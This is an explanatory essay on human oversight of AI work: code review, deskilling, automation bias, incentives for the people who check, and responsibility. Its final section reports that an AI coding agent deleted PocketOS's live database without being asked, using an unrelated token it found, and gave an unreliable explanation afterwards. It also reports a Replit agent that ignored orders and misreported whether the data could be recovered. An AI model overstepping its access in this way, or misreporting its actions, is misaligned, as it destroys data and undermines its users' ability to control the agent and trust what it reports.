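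**Trusting the tests.** A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. Developers often read the test results instead of the code, and one argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as a black box. Similarly, the theorem's statement was the only mathematics that people had to read when checking the Riemann proof. But Lean checks that a theorem holds in every case, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody chose. If the postage code passes tests with parcels of 1, 5 and 20 kilograms, it may still crash on the gift card. Tests are also less useful when the agent writes them, because an agent that misunderstands the task can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests.

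Some developers skimmed the agent's changes by looking over function names or reading its summary. One had the agent draw a diagram of how data flowed through a large change. Skimming can reveal a function that doesn't belong, but it is much less likely to reveal something missing, such as a check that customers can open only their own orders. The summary also comes from the system under review, so it may be no more faithful than Claude's account of adding numbers by carrying the 1.

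**Trusting the agent with unfamiliar work.** One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". This is the riskiest of the four approaches, because developers use it when they are least able to recognise a mistake. Another participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing agents helps catch random slips, but not errors that both agents make.

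Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Their study can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, because it relied on what developers said they did. The participants also gave agents fairly small tasks, and agents have since become much more capable. One developer was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype meant only for a demonstration. That seems sensible because a missed error there would do almost no harm, though the same shortcut would be reckless in a bank's software.

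### When delegation pays

Delegating a task is worthwhile if checking the result, plus the expected cost of the errors that the check misses, costs less than doing the task oneself:

C + p × m × L < D.

C is the time spent checking the work, p is the probability that the work contains a serious error, m is the probability that the check misses the error, L is the time lost if it does, and D is the time needed to do the task oneself. C, L and D are in developer hours, and the numbers below are invented.

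Rewriting a slow program that converts customer records to a new format is easy to test. The developer can run the old and new versions on thousands of past records and compare the results automatically. Deciding which employees may see which customer records, and writing the code that enforces this, is more open-ended. The developer has no set of correct answers to check the work against, and a mistake could expose private data.

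| Task and type of check | C | p | m | L | Cost of delegating | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converter, automatic comparison | 0.5 | 20% | 5% | 20 | 0.7 | 6 |
| Access rules, careful reading | 10 | 30% | 40% | 100 | 22 | 16 |
| Access rules, quick skim | 1 | 30% | 80% | 100 | 25 | 16 |
| Access rules for a demonstration, quick skim | 1 | 30% | 80% | 20 | 5.8 | 16 |

Delegating the converter saves almost all of the work because the comparison takes little time and catches nearly all of the serious errors, which occur in one version in five. For the access rules, careful reading takes more than half as long as writing the code and still misses too much, and skimming is worse. Skimming is the best choice for the demonstration, where a careful reading would bring the total to 12.4 hours.

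The result for the access rules depends on the assumption that developers make no mistakes of their own. If the developer's own version had a 10% chance of containing an undetected error that adds 100 hours, doing the task by hand would take 26 hours on average, and delegating it and carefully reading the agent's version would take less time. The formula also leaves out the time spent instructing and correcting the agent. At OpenAI, over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

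*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If this is right, AI makes more errors in open-ended work, where people also catch fewer of them.

Anthropic also reports fast progress on the most open-ended coding tasks, where Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months to reach 76% in May 2026. However, "open-ended" means that the tasks lacked a clear specification, and their outcomes may still be easy to check. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude had to work out how to investigate, but anyone could tell whether the fix worked by seeing whether the jobs stopped crashing. There is no equally obvious sign of whether the access rules are right. The success rate also relies on another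 Claude model, which judged whether the agent had clearly done the task without needing corrections, so an error that neither the user nor the judge noticed would count as a success.

### AI that reviews AI's code

AI could also review the code that people don't have time to read. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced a tool that sends several agents to look for bugs and verify each other's findings. The company also tested an automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. Skilled engineers had written that code and missed those bugs.

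*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a team that tries to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or reverts (merged changes that are later undone). Claude first runs the tests, and a separate agent that hasn't seen the earlier work reads the change. More agents then look for bugs and vote on each finding, and a security review can block the merge. A classifier then estimates the risk and sets how many people need to review the change, which can be none.

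Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled and the share reverted fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that the team can review more code without obvious harm. The total number of failures may still have risen. If merged changes exactly doubled and the revert rate fell by exactly 40%, there would be 20% more reverts. Reverts also count only the problems that somebody noticed.

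AI review is also cheap, at an estimated $15–25 per review according to daily.dev. Suppose a review is equivalent to 0.2 hours of work and catches a third of the errors that a person misses. Delegating the access rules then takes the equivalent of 18.2 hours if a person reads the code carefully and 17.2 if they skim it. Neither saves time over writing the code by hand, but skimming now takes less time overall than careful reading, so a good AI reviewer can give people a reason to read less.

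This assumes that the AI reviewer's blind spots differ from those of whoever wrote the code. Anthropic's one-third figure came from code written by people, and Claude may be worse at finding its own mistakes. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) calls the team's process good but objects that every reviewer in it is Claude. paddo's own logs contained 51 cases in which a second model reviewed a change that Claude had passed, and it found a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one developer's records, and another review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. Still, that is a lot of serious bugs to find after a review, and adding a different company's model is an inexpensive precaution.

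Bodkin and colleagues object more broadly. They accept AI review as an aid, but argue that it can't replace human understanding until someone has shown that it is adequate, and they call approval without comprehension meaningless. That is too strong for something like the record converter, where a person can approve the result on good evidence without reading the code, but it is more convincing for the access rules. Anthropic's training material says that AI review lets people concentrate on whether a change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. But a person who has not read the code has to rely on the AI reviewers to report where the code departs from the plan, so this approach makes the first of the developers' shortcuts official practice.

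Understanding the code also matters after the review, because when software fails in a way nobody foresaw, someone has to work out why. An earlier approval doesn't help an Anthropic employee who no longer knows what the code was doing. An AI agent may find the cause faster than any person could, as Claude did with the crashing jobs, but if it can't, there may be nobody who understands the code well enough to take over.

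Companies are already reducing people's role in code review further. Anthropic's earlier review tool left approval to a person. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026), in November 2026 the company released a beta of Claude Ship, whose agents review, fix and approve pull requests under policies the team sets. The Claude Code team's rule is "You land it, you own it", so whoever merges a change answers for it, regardless of how much of it they have read.

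The software company Honeycomb now aims to keep each incident easy to contain, rather than to stop the number of incidents from rising. Its *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74 as AI came to write at least 82.6% of its new code, and that incidents grew roughly in proportion. In the example of the access rules, halving the loss from a missed error to 50 hours would reduce the expected time for delegating with a skim to 13 hours, less than the 16 it takes to write the code by hand. Delegation would then be worthwhile even if nobody understood the code any better, provided that someone notices each failure and can still undo it.

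## What happens to the people who check AI work

People are usually responsible for noticing failures and stepping in, and other industries had many such jobs before AI wrote any software. By the early 1980s, computers handled much of the routine control of industrial plants while operators watched. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this leaves operators with the rare, difficult interventions and removes the practice that would prepare them.

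### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who see the operator as unreliable automate as much of the job as they can. The operator keeps the tasks the designers could not automate, and also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from a computer requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a plant's output to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. An operator who has spent years watching a computer may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people develop and retain it by using it and seeing the results. Yet the operator takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.

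Watching is also difficult. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for operators to judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

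Bainbridge wrote that for a person to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods, criteria and a speed that the person can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. Most current AI systems do not meet this condition. Bainbridge also suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

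Her paper is a short argument with little data on how fast skills fade. She also worried that later operators would never get the chance to learn their trade by running plants by hand, as those of her time had. Researchers can now test both concerns by studying experts who start using AI and newcomers who learn with it.

### Programmers learning with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and to write code that retrieves records and handles any that are missing. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions on request. Everyone then took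 a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about 15% of the available marks, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The group also finished about two minutes sooner, but that could easily be due to chance. However, all 26 people in the AI group completed both tasks, while four in the other group did not.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code), as Bainbridge's account would predict. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, so they got practice and feedback that the others missed. Debugging is also one of the skills a person most needs when reviewing AI-written code.

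How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
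| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people in the last row delegated the writing and still did very well on the quiz, but there were only two of them. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been people who would have learned more with any approach.

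The experiment covered about half an hour of work and tested people immediately afterwards, so it can't show how much either group would remember months later. The researchers also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged shortcuts. They expect people to learn even less from AI agents than from a chat assistant, since agents require less thought from the user. That seems likely, but they didn't test it.

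It can also be hard to make people practise without AI. In an earlier pilot study, about 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and around 25% did so in a second pilot despite stricter warnings. New programmers might similarly break a workplace rule that requires them to write some code by hand.

Other controlled studies have had similar results. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), they repeatedly find that AI improves people's immediate performance, but that their later performance without it stays flat or falls, depending on how they used it. The paper warns that these results do not establish that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Companies collect plenty of data on how people use skills they already have, but very little on whether newcomers are acquiring them.

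### Colonoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can help by drawing a box on the screen around anything suspicious. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

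In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

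A drop of that size would matter to patients, but the study can't establish that AI caused it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI and that the two periods were short. The patients may have differed from one period to the next, or the rate may have varied with the season. The review found no other study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skills.

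A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across.

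| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may be temporary. They cite a study in which doctors using AI moved their eyes less. Doctors who are used to having a box appear may therefore search less actively, then return to their old habits once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had picked up a bad habit but not forgotten how to find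 adenomas. Their patients would still have been worse off, and a hospital could not fix this just by having doctors do some colonoscopies without AI, because the Polish doctors were already doing that.

The Norwegian trial is also a weak test of skill loss. The experienced doctors' results did not improve with AI, so they may have paid little attention to it and had no reason to become dependent on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Still, the plausible change in the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI ranged from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely.

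Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after AI was introduced. This study has the same weakness, since doctors may have been improving for other reasons.

So the evidence supports Bainbridge's worry about newcomers better than her worry about experts, at least over periods of months. Colonoscopy is a mild test of her worry about experts, because doctors using AI still steer the camera and look at the screen, which gives them far more practice than someone who approves an agent's finished work.

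### Automation bias

People can also miss errors that they are capable of finding. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias in simulated cockpits and distinguished two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the automated system did not flag it, and errors of commission when they follow the system's instruction even though other available evidence contradicts it.

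*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. They steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The aid was right about 88 events, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Skitka's team had told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

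| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 88 events the aid got right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed among the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved the students' overall performance but made them much worse at noticing events it failed to announce. Students without the aid noticed nearly all of the six unannounced events, while those with it missed about two in five. Those with the aid underestimated its reliability, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. But students who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

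In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member to help watch made no difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid or telling students in training that they must check each one. Only teaching them about automation bias helped. It reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not the number of unannounced events they missed.

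These were students doing an unfamiliar task for course credit, but professionals are affected too. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses evidence that wrong AI advice made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience, and that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

### Whether accountability makes people check

If people check less because they feel the machine has taken over responsibility, holding them accountable for the result might restore their attention. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this with professional pilots in simulated flights. Holding the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automated system more and made fewer errors.

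That second finding came from an analysis done after the experiment, and it doesn't show that feeling accountable caused pilots to check more, since conscientious pilots may be more likely to do both. In a later experiment by the same group, making people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions did reduce automation bias. The results may differ because pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so a researcher's extra demand adds little.

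A company that names a person as responsible for an AI system's work therefore can't assume that the person will check it. On the Claude Code team, whoever merges a change owns it, so it is clear whom to ask about the change afterwards. Whether this rule also improves checking depends on whether the programmers feel responsible for code they did not write and have time to check it.

### Why better AI makes checking more expensive

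Checking also takes effort, and as AI improves, that effort turns up errors less often. *When better AI makes oversight harder*, an article by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes how the business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon model this problem.

In a simple version, checking an item costs the checker 1 dollar's worth of effort and always reveals an error if there is one. The employer pays a reward R for each error found. If the AI makes an error with probability p, checking is worthwhile for the checker when

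p × R ≥ 1, or R ≥ 1/p.

At an error rate of 5%, the reward must be at least 20 dollars. At 0.1%, it must be 1,000 dollars.

The employer's average cost per item stays at 1 dollar, because it pays the larger reward less often. But the cost of finding each error rises to 1,000 dollars, which may be well worth paying for a missed tumour but far too much for a misspelt street name. Few people would want to depend on a reward that comes once in a thousand items, and some would be tempted to report errors that aren't there.

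The problem is much worse if the employer can see only whether the final result is correct. It can't tell a checker who corrected the AI from one who approved a correct answer without looking, so it has to reward both. Checking still raises the chance of earning the reward by only p, so the reward must be 1/p dollars, but now the employer pays it for nearly every item. The cost per item rises from about 20 dollars at a 5% error rate to about 1,000 dollars at 0.1%. Fining people for missed errors doesn't help if the employer can't take back more than it paid for the item.

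Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A company might reasonably respond by delaying better AI, using it unsupervised and accepting occasional failures, or even choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) examined whether a more complex pay scheme, such as a bonus for a checker's accuracy over a whole batch, could avoid the problem. They proved that if pay depends only on accuracy, it must grow without limit as the error rate p approaches zero. But it could grow much more slowly than under a fixed reward per correct item. For a risk-neutral checker, their lower bound on pay grows with log(1/p), so going from a 5% to a 0.1% error rate raises the bound about 2.3-fold, compared with a 50-fold increase for the fixed reward. They do not show that a real scheme could get close to this bound.

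The model assumes that people care only about money and effort, but some pilots checked because they felt responsible. Still, some evidence suggests that people behave as the model predicts. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with the help of AI. Recruiters with the better system spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Those with a weaker system, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more alert and critical, and improved their skills.

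### Planting errors

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose that the employer secretly plant errors in a small share of items and pay a bonus for each one the checker corrects. If 5% of items contain planted errors and each correction pays 20 dollars, the checker earns an average of 1 dollar per item checked (5% × 20 dollars), enough to compensate for the effort. This incentive doesn't depend on how often the AI itself makes errors. The checker can't tell which items contain planted errors, so they have to check every item to find them all.

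Employers could plant errors in AI work to keep the people who check it alert. In 1983, Bainbridge warned against a similar idea, deliberately making computers fail more often, because she thought it would keep operators alert but destroy their trust in the computer. Her objection seems weaker for planted errors, because the employer can tell checkers that some errors are planted and how reliable the AI itself is.

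A bigger obstacle is that planted errors have to resemble real ones, or people will learn to catch only the planted ones. If a hospital planted X-rays on which the AI appeared to have missed a faint patch, its radiologists would become good at checking for faint patches, but this would not prepare them for errors like those of the pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI made and people corrected. These are more realistic, but they include only kinds that somebody has already caught.

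### Predictable weaknesses

The article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others over AI that is equally reliable at everything. Suppose an AI system processes 10,000 insurance claims and gets ten wrong, and checking each claim costs $1. If the errors could be anywhere, finding them all means checking every claim, which costs $10,000, or $1,000 per error. If the checker knows that all ten are among the 100 claims with handwritten receipts, finding them costs $100, or $10 per error. One in ten of those claims is wrong, which is also often enough to keep a person's attention.

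People can often guess from their own experience where a human colleague's mistakes will cluster. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) investigates the hypothesis that people rely too heavily on that experience when predicting how well AI will perform, expecting it to struggle with tasks that people find hard and manage tasks that people find easy. But an AI system that does well on difficult problems may fail at an easy one, as when language models in 2024 miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry".

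Checking takes more work when the AI's errors don't match what people find difficult. If the errors have nothing to do with human difficulty, a checker who picks the 100 claims that look hardest will find an average of 0.1 errors among them, no better than picking 100 at random, and may come away reassured. *Human Learning about AI* points out that an AI system that fails in strange ways can still be well worth using, because it may beat people at the tasks they find hardest.

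People can recover some of the advantage by recording where a system fails. If an insurer logs every error and finds that most involve claims in two currencies, its staff can check those claims first, even if nobody knows why the AI gets them wrong. But a new version of the model may fail on different claims, and the staff would have to learn where that version fails.

### When people and AI do better together

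A person and an AI system together can do better than either alone. In Skitka's first experiment, students without the aid got 83.68 of 100 events right on average. A machine that carried out the aid's instructions would have got 88. Students with the aid averaged 88.67, the best of the three but less than one event better than the machine. If students with the aid had also responded correctly to the 12 events where it failed, they would have got about 95.

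A person who checks AI can make the result worse as well as better. If the AI is wrong with probability p, the checker corrects a share q of its errors and wrongly changes a share r of its correct answers, then the combined error rate is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)r.

A human checker and an AI together outperform the AI alone only if p × q > (1 − p) × r, where p is the AI's error rate, q is the share of its errors that the checker corrects, and r is the share of its correct answers that the checker spoils. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a checker who corrects half of its errors helps as long as they spoil fewer than about 1 in 38 correct answers. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, the same checker must spoil fewer than about 1 in 2,000. A checker who improves the results of today's system may therefore worsen those of a more accurate one, even if they work in the same way.

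The checker also has to spot the AI's errors, and someone who works differently from the AI may find them obvious. A person who found the same cases difficult as the AI would miss most of them. People lose much of the advantage of working differently when the machine directs their attention. In the cockpit experiment, students using the aid noticed only 59% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events.

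Checking is easiest when the AI points to something that a person can quickly judge. In colonoscopy, the system draws a box and the doctor looks at that spot, so a false alarm usually takes only a moment to dismiss. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that randomised trials have consistently found higher adenoma detection rates when doctors use AI, especially for very small growths. The system can't perform a colonoscopy by itself, so these trials compare doctors with and without it. The benefit is less certain in ordinary practice, where some studies have found no improvement. Doctors using AI also remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which may mean unnecessary procedures that don't prevent cancer. The review finds no agreement yet on how doctors and AI should divide the work.

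Reviewers can avoid much of the bias by making their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, then looking again wherever the two disagree. This also keeps them in practice. However, it takes as long as doing the work without AI, so it suits an X-ray that a radiologist would have read anyway far better than a 600-line program change that nobody had planned to write by hand.

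## An AI agent that deleted a company's database: who is responsible

People can check an AI system's actions in advance only if the system pauses before taking them. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Nobody had asked for the deletion, which took nine seconds and was over before anyone had a chance to stop it.

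### The deletion and the recovery

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account the following day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers never see, when it encountered a login credential that did not match. A human programmer would probably have asked Crane for the right one. The agent instead tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage on the servers of Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems.

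To do this, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to an online service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume it deleted held the live database. The staging and live environments used the same volume name, according to Aquino (2026) in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*.

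On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. The backups also seemed to be gone, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The data still existed because Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* mentions a remaining three-month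 gap, but Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back, and Crane also announced that Railway had recovered it. Much of the harm therefore came about because no one told Crane until Sunday that a usable copy existed.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. This explanation, which Crane presents as a confession, is weak evidence of how the deletion happened, for the same reason that Claude's claim to have carried the 1 is weak evidence of how it added. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that AI agents may write what they expect will appease the user.

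The important facts don't depend on the confession, since nobody requested the deletion and the command is public. The confession is still useful because it quotes a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover it. A person would have understood that a rule protecting code from a careless overwrite also protects a customer database.

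### What each company controlled

Four companies had some control over what happened.

| Company | What it controlled | What it could have foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Which files the agent could read, and whether a recent backup existed outside Railway | That agents sometimes delete data |
| Cursor | The instructions and approval steps around the model | That agents sometimes ignore instructions |
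| Anthropic | The model's training | That the model might take drastic steps nobody had requested |
| Railway | What each token could do, and whether customers could undo a deletion | That someone would delete a volume by mistake |

None of them could have predicted this deletion, but similar ones had already made the news. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a database belonging to a user named Lemkin, who complained that it ignored all orders. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Crane himself lists earlier failures of Cursor. In December 2025, a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug after an agent ran commands despite the instruction "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The deletions have continued since. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just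 over 100 seconds.

Crane puts most of the blame on Railway and Cursor. He says every Railway token gives access to everything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, but concedes that the token setup didn't make clear which one to choose and that the easiest path gave too much access.

Railway's position is weakest on how it handled deletions. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, and Abdelwahab had described this delay in an earlier engineering post. When a program sent the same command directly, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Railway removed this difference within days of the incident, which suggests it could have done so earlier. Tom's Hardware interpreted the company's explanation as admitting some blame.

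PocketOS made the mistake of relying on backups stored with Railway. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and keeping a second copy with another provider is a standard precaution against any accident, with or without AI. Crane says the warning was buried. Still, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, reasonably lists PocketOS as both a deployer of the system and a victim.

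Cursor's and Anthropic's responsibility is harder to judge. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems, but Crane doesn't say in his post whether he had set the tool to require approval before running commands. Anthropic trained the model that chose the deletion, but knew nothing about PocketOS's files or Railway's tokens. ABC News asked both companies for comment, but Leib's report contains no reply from either.

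### The argument for a responsibility gap

Each company could say that it never chose to delete anything. The philosopher and programmer Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with some machines this defence would succeed for everyone. His argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to act differently.
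2. With an ordinary machine, this control belongs to the operator as long as the machine works as the manufacturer specified. If it doesn't, responsibility falls on the manufacturer.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict or control everything it does.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

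Control of a product normally passes from its maker to its user. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, though the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a costly missed meeting. The lift has no defect, since it learns by trial and error and occasional errors are part of how it works. Matthias thought society would not give up such machines and would therefore have to deal with the responsibility gap.

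Claude Opus 4.6 does not quite fit this description, because its weights stay fixed while people use it. But its behaviour depends on whatever it reads during a task, even a stray token in an unrelated file, so its makers cannot list in advance what it will do. Matthias's third step therefore still holds, though the machine is unpredictable for a different reason.

### Choosing, sharing and agreeing in advance

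Requiring control looks too strict if it means control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer but is still responsible for choosing to drive. Similarly, people can be responsible for choosing to deploy a machine they know is unpredictable. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without proper warnings. He calls that a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative.

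Several precautions were possible in the PocketOS case. Crane could have run the agent where it could not read the token, and Railway could have delayed the deletion. But people who deploy an agent are responsible for the risk they took, which may be smaller than the harm that followed. Giving an agent a routine task in a test environment seemed like a small risk, and it usually is.

People often share responsibility, but Matthias's second step assumes that it belongs either to the operator or to the manufacturer. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes philosopher Sven Nyholm's proposal to treat people and machines as collaborators, with the people as supervisors. A manager can be responsible for an employee's work without controlling each action, and the same could be true of someone who directs an agent. The PocketOS deletion depended on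 an agent that took drastic steps, a token it could read, the token's overly broad permissions and a command that couldn't be undone. Removing any one of these would have prevented the loss or made it trivial.

Sharing responsibility also lets each party blame the others. Medsker and Virmani (2026) warn in *The accountability vacuum* that when no single actor controls every link in the chain, a failure becomes "everyone's and no one's". Crane's customers, who had never heard of Railway's tokens, should not have to work out each party's share of the responsibility before anyone helps them.

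One way to avoid that is to assign responsibility in advance, regardless of who could predict what would go wrong. The law can require a dog's owner to pay for a bite even if the owner could not have predicted it. A contract could likewise make a software company pay for its agent's mistakes, and insurance could spread the cost. Matthias mentions taxes and insurance as ways society already pays for accidents that are nobody's fault.

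Responsibility covers more than payment. Danaher describes a European Commission report that separates several gaps, including a *compensation gap*, where nobody pays, an *accountability gap*, where nobody publicly explains the harm, and a *culpability gap*, where nobody is to blame. In the PocketOS case, advance agreements could close the compensation gap. Crane and Railway each gave a public account and Railway changed its system, which partly closed the accountability gap. Several people were arguably careless, but no person decided to delete the volume, and perhaps no one deserves blame for that choice.

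The philosopher Daniel Tigard would say that nothing is missing there. As Danaher summarises his view, demanding someone to blame makes no sense if the machine is not a fitting target and no human is connected to the harm in the right way. This seems right about what remains in the PocketOS case once each company has answered for its own precautions, but it would be a poor excuse for not answering for them. Matthias now emphasises power as well as prediction. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

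### Blaming the nearest person, or the machine

Even when someone is responsible for a failure, the wrong person can be blamed. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for a failure in a complex automated system often falls on a human operator who had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

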